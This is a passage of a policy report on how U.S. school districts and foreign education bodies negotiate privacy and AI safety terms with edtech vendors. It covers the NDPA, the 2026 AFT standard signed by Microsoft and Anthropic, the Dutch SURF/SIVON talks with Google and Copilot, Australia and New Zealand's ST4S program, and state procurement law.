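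Signing also involves very little checking. The vendor lists the data it collects, marks a security framework and signs. The district is supposed to check that the form is complete, but nobody has to compare it with the product. Illuminate Education, which was removed from the Student Privacy Pledge over a breach, also signed the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* with Lombard School District 44.

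Defenders of the NDPA reply that a shared contract gives district staff more time to oversee vendors. The article in CPO Magazine points out that one or two employees may handle all the technology, purchasing and security in a small district. If they don't have to negotiate each agreement, they can use the time to monitor vendors and prepare for breaches. The article also argues that a rural district now gets the same basic terms as a large city. This second argument is stronger, and the Waterford-Halfmoon signature illustrates it. The article's adoption figures don't show whether staff have used the saved time for monitoring or for their many other duties.

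Wallis told the legislators that his district, Mount Mansfield, pays a nonprofit cooperative $1 per student per year to negotiate its agreements, watch for breaches and changes in vendors' terms, and hold vendors to their obligations. This is cheap for a district that uses more than 110 software products. He acknowledged that not all Vermont districts have the same level of oversight, and suggested that the state require the model agreements and perhaps fund the review service for everyone. His proposal would help most in districts that now sign the agreement and never check whether vendors follow it.

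Some districts have begun to write the missing AI terms themselves. Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* requires vendors to disclose which AI models a product uses, where the training data came from, how the model is improved and whether the product's AI features are for teachers or students. Another district that wants those answers has to draft its own addendum and persuade the vendor to accept it, as districts did with privacy terms before 2015.

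## The 2026 teachers' union standard, clause by clause

A district that doesn't want to draft its own AI terms can now ask Microsoft or Anthropic for terms that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) negotiated. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract between each company and the union's teacher-training academy, written so that districts can copy its terms into their own contracts. The AFT standard restricts AI training on student data more tightly than the NDPA does, and it bans companion chatbots. It is much weaker on how a chatbot should treat a student in distress.

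### How the union got two companies to sign

The union set up the academy in July 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). It also wanted companies that work in schools to accept what it called "gold standards" for safety and privacy. In May 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week (2026) that the companies had been slow to sign because they would have to change their products. If she is right, the delay counts in the standard's favor, because it suggests that the standard requires more than the companies already do.

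Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the deal on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later, about a week after New York City had barred most of its students from using AI. Los Angeles had also just announced restrictions. The AFT describes months of intense negotiations before the deal, so the restrictions can't fully explain it, but they gave Microsoft a good reason to conclude the talks.

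In mid-September, Gecker (2026) reported in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* that OpenAI called Microsoft's signing an "important milestone" and looked forward to "finalizing our own agreement". Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). On 2 December, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* named Anthropic, but not OpenAI, as having joined Microsoft.

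Google is the most important company that has not signed, because it supplies more school technology in the United States than any other company. Weingarten contacted Google before the September announcement, hoping it would sign. Google did not answer Gecker's question about whether it would offer similar protections, and by December it was in a public dispute with districts over AI in its search engine. KEYT had noted earlier that the union was working with the other three companies but not with Google, which has its own AI training for teachers.

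### How a district adds the terms

According to Gioino, Smith said at the announcement that the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, even if the district did nothing. But the contract he had signed two days earlier applies only to customers that have "opted in", and a company has to offer the terms only "upon request". Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, also describes protections that districts "can add". A district that has done nothing should therefore assume that it has no new rights.

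Opting in should be easy. The district asks Microsoft for the terms, and the two sides put them in the privacy agreement, the license or a separate rider. According to the fact sheet, the district doesn't have to renegotiate or renew its contract. The wording can differ from the original as long as it protects students at least as well. But the standard has no public registry like the NDPA's, so districts can't easily look up the wording that others got.

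Justin Spelhaug, who leads Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by 2 December. That is roughly 0.2 percent of American districts, and those districts had not necessarily signed. It is too early to call this a failure, because the terms had been available for only a month, in the middle of a school year. Smith's remark may have discouraged applications, since a superintendent who believed it had no reason to apply.

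### The strong terms

The ban on training is the best part of the standard. Microsoft may not use what students or educators type, upload or receive to train or improve an AI model. The ban also covers data Microsoft collected before signing, and continues after the contract ends. It applies even to data stripped of identifying details, which the NDPA lets vendors use to improve their products.

Under one of two exceptions, Microsoft may use conversations to improve a safeguard that detects dangers such as self-harm or grooming, provided it uses as little data as possible and keeps the results out of its general models. This seems sensible because a filter built without examples of how students write about distress will probably miss some of it.

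The other exception is for "telemetry", technical data about how people use the product that can't reasonably be linked to anyone. Microsoft may use telemetry to fix faults and improve products, but not to train generative models or profile students. Sparks doubts that such data always stay anonymous. She imagines a student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine, and a teacher's request for help writing to a child whose parents are divorcing after the same trip. Together, the two texts could identify the child. She adds that researchers have re-identified people in other anonymized data but haven't tested this with students' data. Text that revealing shouldn't count as telemetry under the standard's definition, but Microsoft decides what counts, and districts can't observe those decisions.

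A district can't verify the training ban from outside either. A senior Microsoft officer has to confirm to the academy in writing each year that the company complied, but only if the academy asks.

Other terms are easier to check. Some AI products now include agents, features that act for the user by sending messages, submitting work or buying things. For students, any agent that acts outside Microsoft's own systems must be off until a district administrator turns it on. A technician can test this in a few minutes with a student account. The default may not cover an agent that submits homework inside Microsoft Teams, although a later sentence seems to require district approval for that too.

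The companion ban covers features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", to simulate friendship, to draw out sensitive information or to keep students engaged for longer than the task requires. The word "designed" makes a breach hard to prove. If a lonely student comes to treat a homework tutor as her best friend, Microsoft has broken the ban only if it designed the tutor to have that effect, and the best evidence of that would be inside the company. Still, Microsoft would find it hard to defend a tutor that produced the words "I'm your friend" in a test.

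Microsoft must notify the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected data breach. The NDPA also allows 72 hours, but the period starts only when the vendor confirms the breach. Microsoft must also publish a list of its subprocessors and give districts a way to be notified of new ones. If a district objects to a new subprocessor on reasonable grounds and gets no satisfactory answer, it can cancel the affected subscription without a penalty.

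Finally, a district that has added the terms can end the contract for a material breach that Microsoft fails to fix, and it can seek damages. These remedies, which the union's leaders emphasized, depend on the district's existing agreement, so a limit on damages in the Microsoft license would presumably still apply. The NDPA lets a district end the contract over any breach, without waiting for the company to fix it. A district with both agreements keeps this stronger termination right, because the AFT standard can't reduce a protection the district already has.

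### The weak points

The terms apply only to generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for education. They exclude general-purpose products for office work, communication or search, even when schools buy them. If Google signed the same text, the AI summaries in its search results would probably be excluded. The contract doesn't list the products it covers. Speaker Coach, which helps students practice presentations, appears to be covered, because Microsoft negotiated an exemption for it from some of the data limits. Copilot is harder to classify, since Microsoft sells it to offices as well as schools, and it is one of the general AI products Chicago has approved. A district should get Microsoft to list the covered products by name in the rider.

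The standard is precise about security. Microsoft must fix critical security flaws within 30 days, cut off departing employees' access within 24 hours and keep access logs for 180 days. For self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse and violence, Microsoft "must evaluate risk mitigations", including its crisis protocols, but the standard doesn't define how, by whom or what result would be good enough. The academy's own pre-rollout checklist has 25 steps, but only two involve trying something out (the administrative tools and the data export). The academy's privacy officer only has to review the crisis protocols.

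The security clauses probably have numeric requirements because the industry already had numbers to borrow. There is no accepted pass mark for a chatbot's response to a suicidal child, only the marks that testers such as Common Sense Media set for themselves. That is a fair excuse for a first version, but the negotiators could have required Microsoft to publish its failure rates and let each district set its own pass mark.

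The standard gives a company whatever time is "reasonable under the circumstances" to cure a breach. The academy can't expel a company that is still working diligently on a repair, and disputes first go to senior representatives on both sides. This process governs the academy's remedies, while a district's cure period depends on its own contract, so the rider should specify a number of days. The standard partly makes up for its vague cure period by letting the academy, the union or a district go straight to court to stop banned training or a material threat to student safety.

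A company can also leave the standard on 60 days' notice. The bans on training with student data and selling that data would still apply to it, and a district that had already added the terms should keep them for the rest of its contract. The standard makes this explicit only for companies the academy expels, so the rider should cover both expulsion and voluntary departure. Districts that had not yet applied, currently nearly all of them, would lose the offer.

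Microsoft's ISO 42001 certificate isn't due until 31 December 2027, almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. The standard lets a company sign while it is still pursuing a certificate. The certificate wouldn't show how a chatbot behaves, so the delay matters less than it may seem.

Districts lose more by being unable to enforce the equity study, the only part of the standard that requires outside researchers to publish evidence of how the products perform. Within 12 months, Microsoft has to pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The academy or an academic institution picks the researchers, and Microsoft can't edit, delay or block what they publish. If the study never appears, only the academy and the union can complain, and they have to use the same slow process of consultation and repair.

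Districts can't enforce the promise of guides for families either, though Microsoft seems to have kept it. The guides were due on 6 December, 90 days after signing, and the company published one on 2 December.

The drafting also seems hurried. After a contract ends, one clause requires breach notices for as long as the company holds the data, but another ends that duty after two years. The checklist refers to "required 30-day notices," but none of the ten principles requires them. Microsoft has up to 180 days to delete data from its active systems after a district asks, three times as long as the NDPA allows. A district can correct these problems in its rider if it notices them.

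### Microsoft's version and Anthropic's

The National Academy for AI Instruction's contract with Anthropic is two pages shorter than its contract with Microsoft but has the same definitions, exclusion of general-purpose products, two-year term and opening to the training ban. The biggest differences come from what each company sells to schools and how the terms reach existing customers.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
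|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Length of signed version | 31 pages | 29 pages |
| Product | AI products designed mainly for education, which the contract doesn't list | Claude for Teachers |
| Users | Students and staff | Staff only |
| Existing school contracts | A district can add the terms from 1 November | The terms apply automatically, according to the union |

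Automatic coverage would solve low uptake. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) relays the union's statement that the standard automatically applies to Anthropic's agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. However, the contract with Anthropic contains the same "opted in" wording as Microsoft's. A district that wants to rely on the union's statement should email Anthropic for written confirmation.

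Anthropic also had less to give up. Its terms for schools already barred it from training models on customers' content. It limits Claude for Teachers to educators because its policy restricts Claude to adults, so the standard's rules about students' agents and companions barely apply. The standard still gives districts enforceable terms with the company that built the model.

Districts get the product free, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*. A district that pays nothing has no fees to withhold or recover, so it would have to prove some other loss to collect damages.

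The standard may not protect a teacher who signed up alone, because it covers use under an agreement between the company and a school or district. Anthropic's promise not to misuse student work also doesn't give the teacher permission to share it. Sparks reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might violate FERPA.

### If a chatbot mishandles a disclosure of self-harm

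Suppose a district has added the standard to its Microsoft contract, and a thirteen-year-old tells a Microsoft chatbot that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot replies kindly but never mentions a trusted adult or a crisis line, and nobody at her school gets an alert.

The district's lawyer would start by checking whether the standard covers this chatbot. If it is a general-purpose assistant, it may not. If another company built it on a model that Microsoft hosts, the district has to look to that company, which hasn't signed anything with the union. Assume that the chatbot is covered. The lawyer then has these terms to work with:

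| Term | Does it help? |
|---|---|
| 72-hour breach notice | No. A "breach" here means unauthorized access to data, or their disclosure, alteration or destruction |
| Ban on companion features | Only if Microsoft designed the chatbot to encourage dependency or draw out confidences |
| Safety exception to the training ban | No. It permits Microsoft to look for signs of self-harm but doesn't require it |
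| Duty to evaluate risk mitigations | Only if Microsoft never did the evaluation |
| Process for reporting harm | Partly. The student, her family or the school can report what happened, but Microsoft has no deadline to answer |
| District control over settings | Yes. The district can switch the product off for her grade |

The fourth row matters most. The academy can treat Microsoft's failure to produce a required evaluation as a material breach, but if Microsoft produces the evaluation and the chatbot still fails the girl, Microsoft has probably kept its promise. A lawyer could cite the standard's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", and argue that a careless evaluation doesn't count. A judge might accept that argument, but a district shouldn't rely on it.

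The district's most useful power is therefore to turn the chatbot off, which it can do the same afternoon without proving a breach. It could also ask a court for an emergency order, but that would add little once the chatbot is off. The district would need a breach to end the contract or win damages, and there probably wasn't one. The academy can raise the case with Microsoft, which would most likely lead to a meeting and a change to the product.

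Because the girl's family isn't a party to the contract, it would have to sue under ordinary law, perhaps for negligence. If the family sued the union or the academy over the chatbot, Microsoft would have to defend the suit and pay any damages. The standard doesn't offer districts the same protection, although a family is more likely to sue the district.

A district can try to close this gap itself, because the standard lets it ask for terms that "meet or exceed" the original. It could put the 200-conversation self-harm test drafted earlier in a rider. But Microsoft only has to offer the standard's own protections, so the district would have to negotiate for anything beyond them.

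### What supporters and critics say

Microsoft and the unions present the standard as a substitute for missing legislation. Smith told reporters it had to "have teeth", and Spelhaug argues that companies must act until legislators write rules. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly said the company's work with teachers depends on trust, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Weingarten still wants the standard written into law. Mulgrew, of the New York City affiliate, told Sparks he still supports the city's ban on student use. He wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting the ban.

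Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for that ban, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" in Keierleber's article because it doesn't address how AI affects students' learning and well-being. She is largely right about learning, since a product can satisfy all ten principles without teaching students anything. But she is too harsh about data, because the standard prohibits training on conversations, even de-identified ones, which is more than most districts could get by themselves.

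Fairplay's Josh Golin told Gecker that schools may mistake good privacy terms for a reason to use the product. The standard makes this more likely by describing itself as "a seal of excellence". As with the Student Privacy Pledge, a busy school board may check only for the seal. Golin also noted that schools use thousands of AI products from smaller companies. Many of these companies would struggle to sign, because the standard requires four security, privacy and AI management certifications, or a target date for each.

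Privacy specialists are more favorable. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gecker that the standard goes "above and beyond" what the law requires of vendors. She hopes it will spare districts from negotiating alone with large companies, since a district's protections have often depended on how much it can spend. But she added that until others sign, the agreement shows how hard it is to set AI standards without legislation. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out to Keierleber that this is far from the first industry-led effort of its kind.

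Laird's hope is reasonable insofar as making a request is as easy for a rural district as for a large city. But the two dozen inquiries suggest that most districts haven't made one. A small district also needs someone to read the contract, name the products and set a cure period, and districts with lawyers will do this better.

### The companies that fund the academy

Both signatories and OpenAI, which is still negotiating, help fund the academy that holds signatories to the standard. Their $23 million averages $4.6 million a year. The academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive, so it has a lot to lose if a funder withdraws.

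Critics noticed Weingarten's closeness to Anthropic before anyone signed the standard. A commentary on the site of NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, mocked her for lending her name to the launch of Claude for Teachers while the company was encouraging teachers to upload student rosters and attendance data.

There is decent evidence that the companies' money didn't buy the union's general position. Weingarten called for a ban on AI for elementary school students while the companies were funding her academy, and Mulgrew supports a ban that denies them access to the country's largest district. Weingarten also told Education Week that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum, but she benefits from the arrangement, so this is weaker evidence than her public call for a ban. The weak clauses don't prove favoritism. A company's lawyers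 would ask any buyer for a flexible cure period and an exit clause, and districts that took no money from vendors also accepted compromises in the NDPA.

The funding is more worrying for enforcement. If Microsoft breaks the standard, the academy has to accuse one of its own funders, decide whether the repair is adequate and perhaps expel the company in public. It also receives the evidence, including the audit reports and the annual statement on training, but it can choose not to ask for them. It hasn't had a publicly known case, so nobody can yet judge how it will behave. The union could reduce the conflict by giving these decisions to a panel that the companies don't fund, and by publishing each annual statement. Meanwhile, a district that wants the statement should require Microsoft, in its rider, to send it a copy every year.

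## Negotiating as a group

The NDPA and the AFT standard give districts shared terms to sign, but each district still decides alone whether to buy, and the vendor knows this. Districts that negotiate as a group share a negotiator who can afford better lawyers and testers than most of them could alone, and they can threaten to leave together. Whether the vendor gives in depends largely on how much money it would lose and whether it believes the districts would leave.

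### How many districts a threat needs

Suppose a vendor's chatbot alerts nobody when a student mentions self-harm, and a reliable alert would cost $2 million to build. A district with 10,000 students pays $5 per student per year, or $50,000. Half of that is margin, the money left after the vendor has paid the costs of serving the district. Losing the district therefore costs the vendor $25,000 a year, and the alert pays for itself within a year if it keeps 80 such districts from leaving:

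$2,000,000 ÷ $25,000 = 80

The number of districts needed depends on how far ahead the vendor looks and how many of the districts' threats it believes. A vendor that looks three years ahead would build the alert to keep 27 districts. A vendor that thinks only a quarter of the districts mean what they say would wait until 320 had threatened to leave.

Once the alert exists, the vendor will probably give it to every customer, including districts that never complained. But a district that joins the threat to leave may have to retrain its teachers on a different product. Each district would therefore rather let the others make the threat, which economists call free riding. Suppose 100 districts pledge to leave. Each can assume that the other 99 are enough, and the vendor can encourage it to stay with a discount. If 34 stay for 20 percent off, the vendor loses $340,000 a year to the discounts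 and $1.65 million to the 66 departures, slightly less in total than the price of the alert.

Separate renewal dates weaken the threat further. If 80 districts have three-year contracts that end in different years, only about 27 can leave in the first year, and the vendor loses about $670,000. Another 27 can leave a year later, so the vendor's total losses don't reach $2 million until the end of the second year. The vendor can spend that time offering discounts. To threaten a $2 million loss in the first year, the group would need 240 members.

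A group can fix some of these problems. Its members can sign short extensions so that all their contracts end on the same day, and each can put down a deposit that it loses if it makes a separate deal. They also need another product they can switch to, because a vendor has little reason to make concessions to customers who can't leave.

This arithmetic applies only when the vendor has fees to lose. But Dutch negotiators also got Google to change the basic edition of its Workspace software, which it gives schools for free.

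### How Dutch schools got Google to change

SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutions, and SIVON is its counterpart for primary and secondary schools. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a school board is responsible for what its software does with personal data. Before a high-risk use, the board must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of what the product collects, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. The assessment requires expensive technical and legal expertise, according to the Dutch education ministry's briefing note *Informeren Tweede Kamer over DPIA op Google Workspace for Education* (2023), and having every school study the same product would be wasteful. SURF and SIVON therefore commission one assessment of a widely used product and negotiate with the vendor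 for all their members.

Two institutions in Amsterdam and Groningen had the consultancy Privacy Company assess Google's suite. Privacy Company finished the assessment in June 2020 and found ten high risks, according to its *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021). Several of them concerned "diagnostic data", the records of how each person uses the software. Google allowed itself to use these records for 17 purposes and could change the list at any time. A first round of talks ended by March 2021 and removed only two of the ten risks.

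SURF and SIVON then asked the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice. In its *Advies* (2021), issued on 31 May, the regulator advised schools not to start or continue using the suite. If the talks failed, schools without sufficient safeguards of their own would have to stop using it completely before the new school year. The regulator declined to referee the negotiations, saying that the GDPR's basic principles exist so that nobody has to bargain over the level of protection. It also criticized the assessment for paying too little attention to children, because the consultants had mainly studied universities.

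On the same day, the regulator wrote to the education minister asking for a plan to get schools off the suite in time if the talks failed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' letter, *Borging privacy in het onderwijs en de inzet van Google G Suite* (2021), warned that if schools carried on and the regulator found a violation, the regulator could ban the processing or impose a penalty or fine. The warning was directed at the schools, but it strengthened their position against Google. Google no longer had to guess whether they would choose to leave, and each school had less reason to stay while others left. About 52 percent of Dutch primary schools and 36 percent of secondary schools used the suite, according to Privacy Company, and without a deal they would have had to switch in a hurry over the summer holiday.

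Privacy Company announced the deal on 9 August, ten weeks after the regulator's advice. Google agreed to handle the diagnostic data only on the schools' behalf and only for three purposes: providing and improving the services, fixing security problems and bugs, and developing updates. It also promised to publish more about what it collects, to build a tool for administrators to inspect the data, and to develop a version of its Chromebook software with similar limits. The promises covered both the free and paid editions.

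The deal still left Google considerable freedom. "Improving" a service is a broad purpose, much like the NDPA's provision that lets providers use de-identified data to improve products. Google also kept control of the data from YouTube, Maps and other additional services, and could use that data for 33 commercial purposes. Schools have to block those services themselves, though teachers can embed selected YouTube videos in their lessons.

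Google took much longer to deliver the changes than to agree to them. In December 2022 it submitted documents on what it had done. SURF and SIVON had the changes checked. Ten points still fell short, and the check found five new problems. On 7 March 2023 the regulator wrote to the government again, asking it to establish by 15 May whether schools could lawfully use Google's products in the next school year. Ten days later Google agreed to a plan with a final deadline of 9 June, so the regulator's date slipped by several weeks.

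Google met the June deadline. SURF and SIVON concluded that the eight remaining risks were no longer high, and the government's lawyer agreed after asking for some measures to be tightened, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Informeren Tweede Kamer over resultaten DPIA Google Workspace for Education* (2023). The revised Chromebook software was due that August. The process had taken three years from the first assessment and nearly two from the deal. Google also describes three years of work with the Dutch negotiators and says it invested significant time and resources, although it maintains that its privacy standards had always been high.

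SURF and SIVON negotiated for their members, but each school still had to accept the new contract, change its settings and complete its own assessment. According to Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education*, schools should also store their content in the EU, which requires a paid edition, and add encryption to video calls in which people may discuss subjects such as illness or faith. A school that signed the contract but ignored the manual would still face some of the original risks.

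Neighboring Flanders has since tried something similar. *Expertenwerkgroep gegevensbescherming in onderwijs* (De Roo, 2026), a written question to the Flemish education minister, describes a working group of school networks and public bodies that assessed Google's suite and set measures that every school using it must take. The group is also working on an exit strategy, which the Dutch needed at short notice in 2021.

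### The same method applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2024, SURF and Privacy Company assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant that can draw on an organization's emails and documents. In a 213-page assessment published that December, they identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, as Computable reported. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for now and promised to withdraw that advice if Microsoft dealt with the high risks.

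Those risks concerned inaccurate statements about people in Copilot's answers, how long Microsoft kept diagnostic data, how little it explained about that data, and what people received when they asked for their own data. Writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz explained that the company had set itself a target date of 4 April 2025 and believed it had addressed all four risks by then. She added that the changes would benefit all of Microsoft's commercial customers. Companies and districts that had never heard of SURF could therefore benefit from its work. This is free riding on a large scale, but it did not harm SURF, because its members still got the changes.

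The September 2025 reassessment, described in Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), lowered two of the four risks to low and two to medium. The medium risks were Microsoft keeping some usage data for 18 months and inaccurate or incomplete information about people. SURF now told members they could consider limited use if they first wrote clear AI policies, blocked Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitored the quality of work produced with Copilot. It also asked members for copies of any complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would give it better evidence than any single university could gather.

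Both medium risks remained in May 2026, according to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026). Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, defended the 18-month period as the company's general policy and argued that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's answers. So after 17 months the Dutch had won most of what they asked for but had not persuaded Microsoft to shorten that period.

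Microsoft developed a filter in talks with works councils, which represent employees, that is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their workplace messages. The filter did affect Copilot's answers, so organized users can influence how an AI product behaves as well as what happens to its data. But Privacy Company kept the accuracy risk at medium partly because of the lack of options to adjust the filter. A buyer who asks for a filter should also ask who can change it and how to find out when it has blocked something.

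The assessment provides little evidence about children. It covered staff and adult students because Microsoft did not offer the paid education license to minors, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). SLM, the central government's purchasing office, negotiated with Microsoft alongside SURF. It also began a wider assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but suspended it because the method did not suit general-purpose AI, according to SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025). Dutch buyers thus had a well-tested way to assess how Copilot handled personal data, but no equivalent for assessing the rest of its behavior.

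SURF's advice doesn't bind its members either. In September 2026 the University of Twente announced a Copilot pilot for 250 employees, although SURF still saw privacy risks. Henk Swaters, the university's information security chief, said in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) that many people were already using AI and that it was better to provide it safely than to hold it back. The decision was reasonable for one university, and SURF's advice by then allowed limited use. But if enough members start using a product while the talks continue, the vendor has less reason to make further concessions.

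SURF is also building an alternative. SURF (2026) announced that its members are due to get access to a shared AI infrastructure for education and research in January 2027. It has separately been developing EduGenAI, which combines open models on SURF's own servers with pseudonymized access to commercial ones. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* found high risks there too, but concluded that SURF could reduce them all if it met its goals. A working alternative would make a threat to leave Copilot more believable, but leaving Microsoft altogether would be much harder. Van den Beukel's *Kunnen universiteiten zich nog bevrijden uit de greep van big tech?* cites an estimate by Natali Helberger, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, that her university is almost 90 percent dependent on a single American technology company. SURF's spokesman declined to give a figure.

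### Safer Technologies 4 Schools

Australia and New Zealand jointly assess school software through a program called Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), which uses common criteria for security, privacy and online safety. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Education, a school gets a report on what personal information the product collects, how well it meets the standards and how to reduce the risks. Some products earn a badge, but schools can also get reports on those that complete the assessment without one.

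ST4S has added criteria for AI, initially as a pilot. It requires testing for jailbreak attempts, personal information reaching the model and inappropriate output. These tests examine the product's behavior more closely than the Dutch assessments did, but a school still has to ask how many conversations the testers held and what result counted as a pass.

Two features of ST4S could mislead a hurried buyer. First, the program does not assess every use of AI, and it tells vendors to check a list of excluded and high-risk uses before they apply. A product may therefore lack a badge because the program would not assess it, and such products could include the ones that worry parents most. Second, vendors assessed under an earlier version of the criteria may be able to move to the version with AI criteria, but ST4S doesn't guarantee this. A school looking at a badge should check which version it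 refers to and whether the assessment covered the AI features.

ST4S publishes a list of products with badges, but to judge whether the program makes software safer, one would also need to know how many products failed and how many vendors changed something to pass. A vendor that wants to sell in both countries has an obvious reason to earn the badge, and a single assessment spares it many separate questionnaires. But when a vendor falls short, a school with the report still has to decide for itself whether to stop using the product, a decision the Dutch regulator had largely made for schools.

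### What American districts have and lack

The two rounds with Google are the best evidence of why the Dutch succeeded. SURF and SIVON relied on the same privacy law in both, but the first round removed two risks in about nine months, and the second produced a deal on the other eight within ten weeks of the regulator's advice. The early talks and the central government's parallel negotiations with Google may have helped, but the prospect of schools having to stop using Google's products by a fixed date was probably the main reason the second round achieved more.

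The Dutch negotiators have less leverage without a legal threat. In *Videoplatform in het onderwijs*, the cooperative SIVON asks schools to support a request to Google for a school version of YouTube, and admits that it won't be easy to get. But a published assessment may be enough to persuade a smaller vendor to make changes. After SURF found 14 high risks in the personnel and payroll software of the Dutch company AFAS, the company promised to fix them by the end of 2026, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. SURF plans to check the results in early 2027.

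American districts have some legal backing on privacy. An Illinois district can tell a vendor that a contract without the state's required terms would be void, just as a Dutch school could cite the GDPR. The student data laws don't give districts similar backing on how a chatbot should answer a distressed child, so a group that wanted the self-harm test would have to rely mainly on the money it could withhold and the publicity it could create.

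The United States also has organizations that could negotiate for many districts, but they rarely control whether those districts buy. The state alliances spread privacy terms through the NDPA's standing offer, and the AFT negotiated its standard but could not commit any district to leave a vendor. Most bargaining still happens district by district, which the Federation of American Scientists sees as a central weakness. Education Week (2026) reports that many states haven't recommended how districts should contract with AI vendors or run the bidding. A new group would therefore have little official guidance.

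Purchasing cooperatives come closer, because they run one competitive bid and let their members buy from the winners. E&I Cooperative Services, which serves educational institutions, has awarded contracts for generative AI and other software that run from 2026 to 2030, with options until 2035. DLT Solutions' *E&I Cooperative GenAI and Software Solutions IDIQ* promotes one of these contracts, held by a software reseller, as a fast way to buy discounted products from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Autodesk. Speed and price are useful to a district, but they aren't evidence of how an AI product behaves with students. The district should check the contract itself for safety terms and add its own where they are missing.

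A joint bid can include conditions other than price. In its proposal for an AI contract, the study-app company Knowt agreed to sign the NDPA with New York's additional terms if it won. That commitment concerns data, but a cooperative could also make a behavioral test a condition of winning. Like a single district, the cooperative would have the most leverage before the award. Afterwards, it would have few purchases of its own to withhold if members were free to buy elsewhere or not at all.

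The easiest way for American districts to get the missing deadline would be to set it themselves. Many have budget years that end on 30 June, so a group could let its contracts expire on that date and tell the vendor two years ahead what the product must do by then. The Dutch experience with Google suggests that even two years may be tight for a large change. The group would also need to test the product well before the deadline, so that its members still had time to switch to another product over the summer.

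## States and national governments as buyers

A government could strengthen districts' position in three ways. It could require certain terms in every school contract, as Illinois and California do for student data. It could examine products centrally and bar schools from using the ones that fail. Or it could set conditions on its own purchases and hope vendors find it cheaper to sell everyone the same improved product. In 2026, Vermont tried central certification and ended up with a list of products, while California began to set conditions on what state agencies buy.

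### When a state buys and when it regulates

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule lawyers call preemption. A state has more freedom from preemption when it buys than when it regulates, and two Supreme Court cases about labor law show the limits of that freedom.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to do business with any company that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already dealt with and that had nothing to do with the goods it was buying. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require every contractor on its harbor cleanup to accept a union agreement that ruled out strikes, because the agency was trying to get its own project finished, as a private owner might.

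A condition is therefore safest when it concerns the product the school will use. A state that refuses to buy a chatbot until it passes the self-harm test acts much like the harbor agency. If it instead refuses to buy anything from a company because the company sells companion chatbots to teenagers at home, it looks more like Wisconsin and would be vulnerable if a federal law covered the same conduct. These were labor cases, so a court could draw the line somewhat differently for AI.

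In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to preempt state AI laws and have federal agencies penalize states that don't comply. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, disputes that an executive order can preempt a state law. The order also calls for a federal statute to preempt state AI laws, but under the order that proposal must leave alone lawful state rules on child safety and on a state's own procurement and use of AI.

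That exemption helps states that act as buyers, but it covers only the proposed statute. The order's other parts, which set up a task force to sue states and threaten some of their federal funding, don't include it. Rumberger Kirk's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a law firm's analysis of a Florida bill on school AI, concludes that the order probably has little effect on rules for schools. It adds that a law forcing AI companies to disclose information could still raise First Amendment problems. A state that wants test results from a vendor is in a stronger legal position if it asks for them as a condition of sale than if it requires them by law.

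### Vermont's attempt to certify school software

Vermont's H.650 began as probably the first bill in the country to propose statewide certification of school software, according to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, the law firm DRM's review of the legislative session. Starting in July 2027, the original text (Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to educational technology products*, 2026) would have barred schools from using any student-facing product that the secretary of state had not certified. Vendors would have had to register every year for $100 or pay $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year.

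The secretary would have written the certification standards after considering, among other things, whether a product fits the state curriculum, what advantages it has over nondigital methods, and whether it tracks location, uses AI or encourages compulsive use. The state could also have published a list of products that failed.

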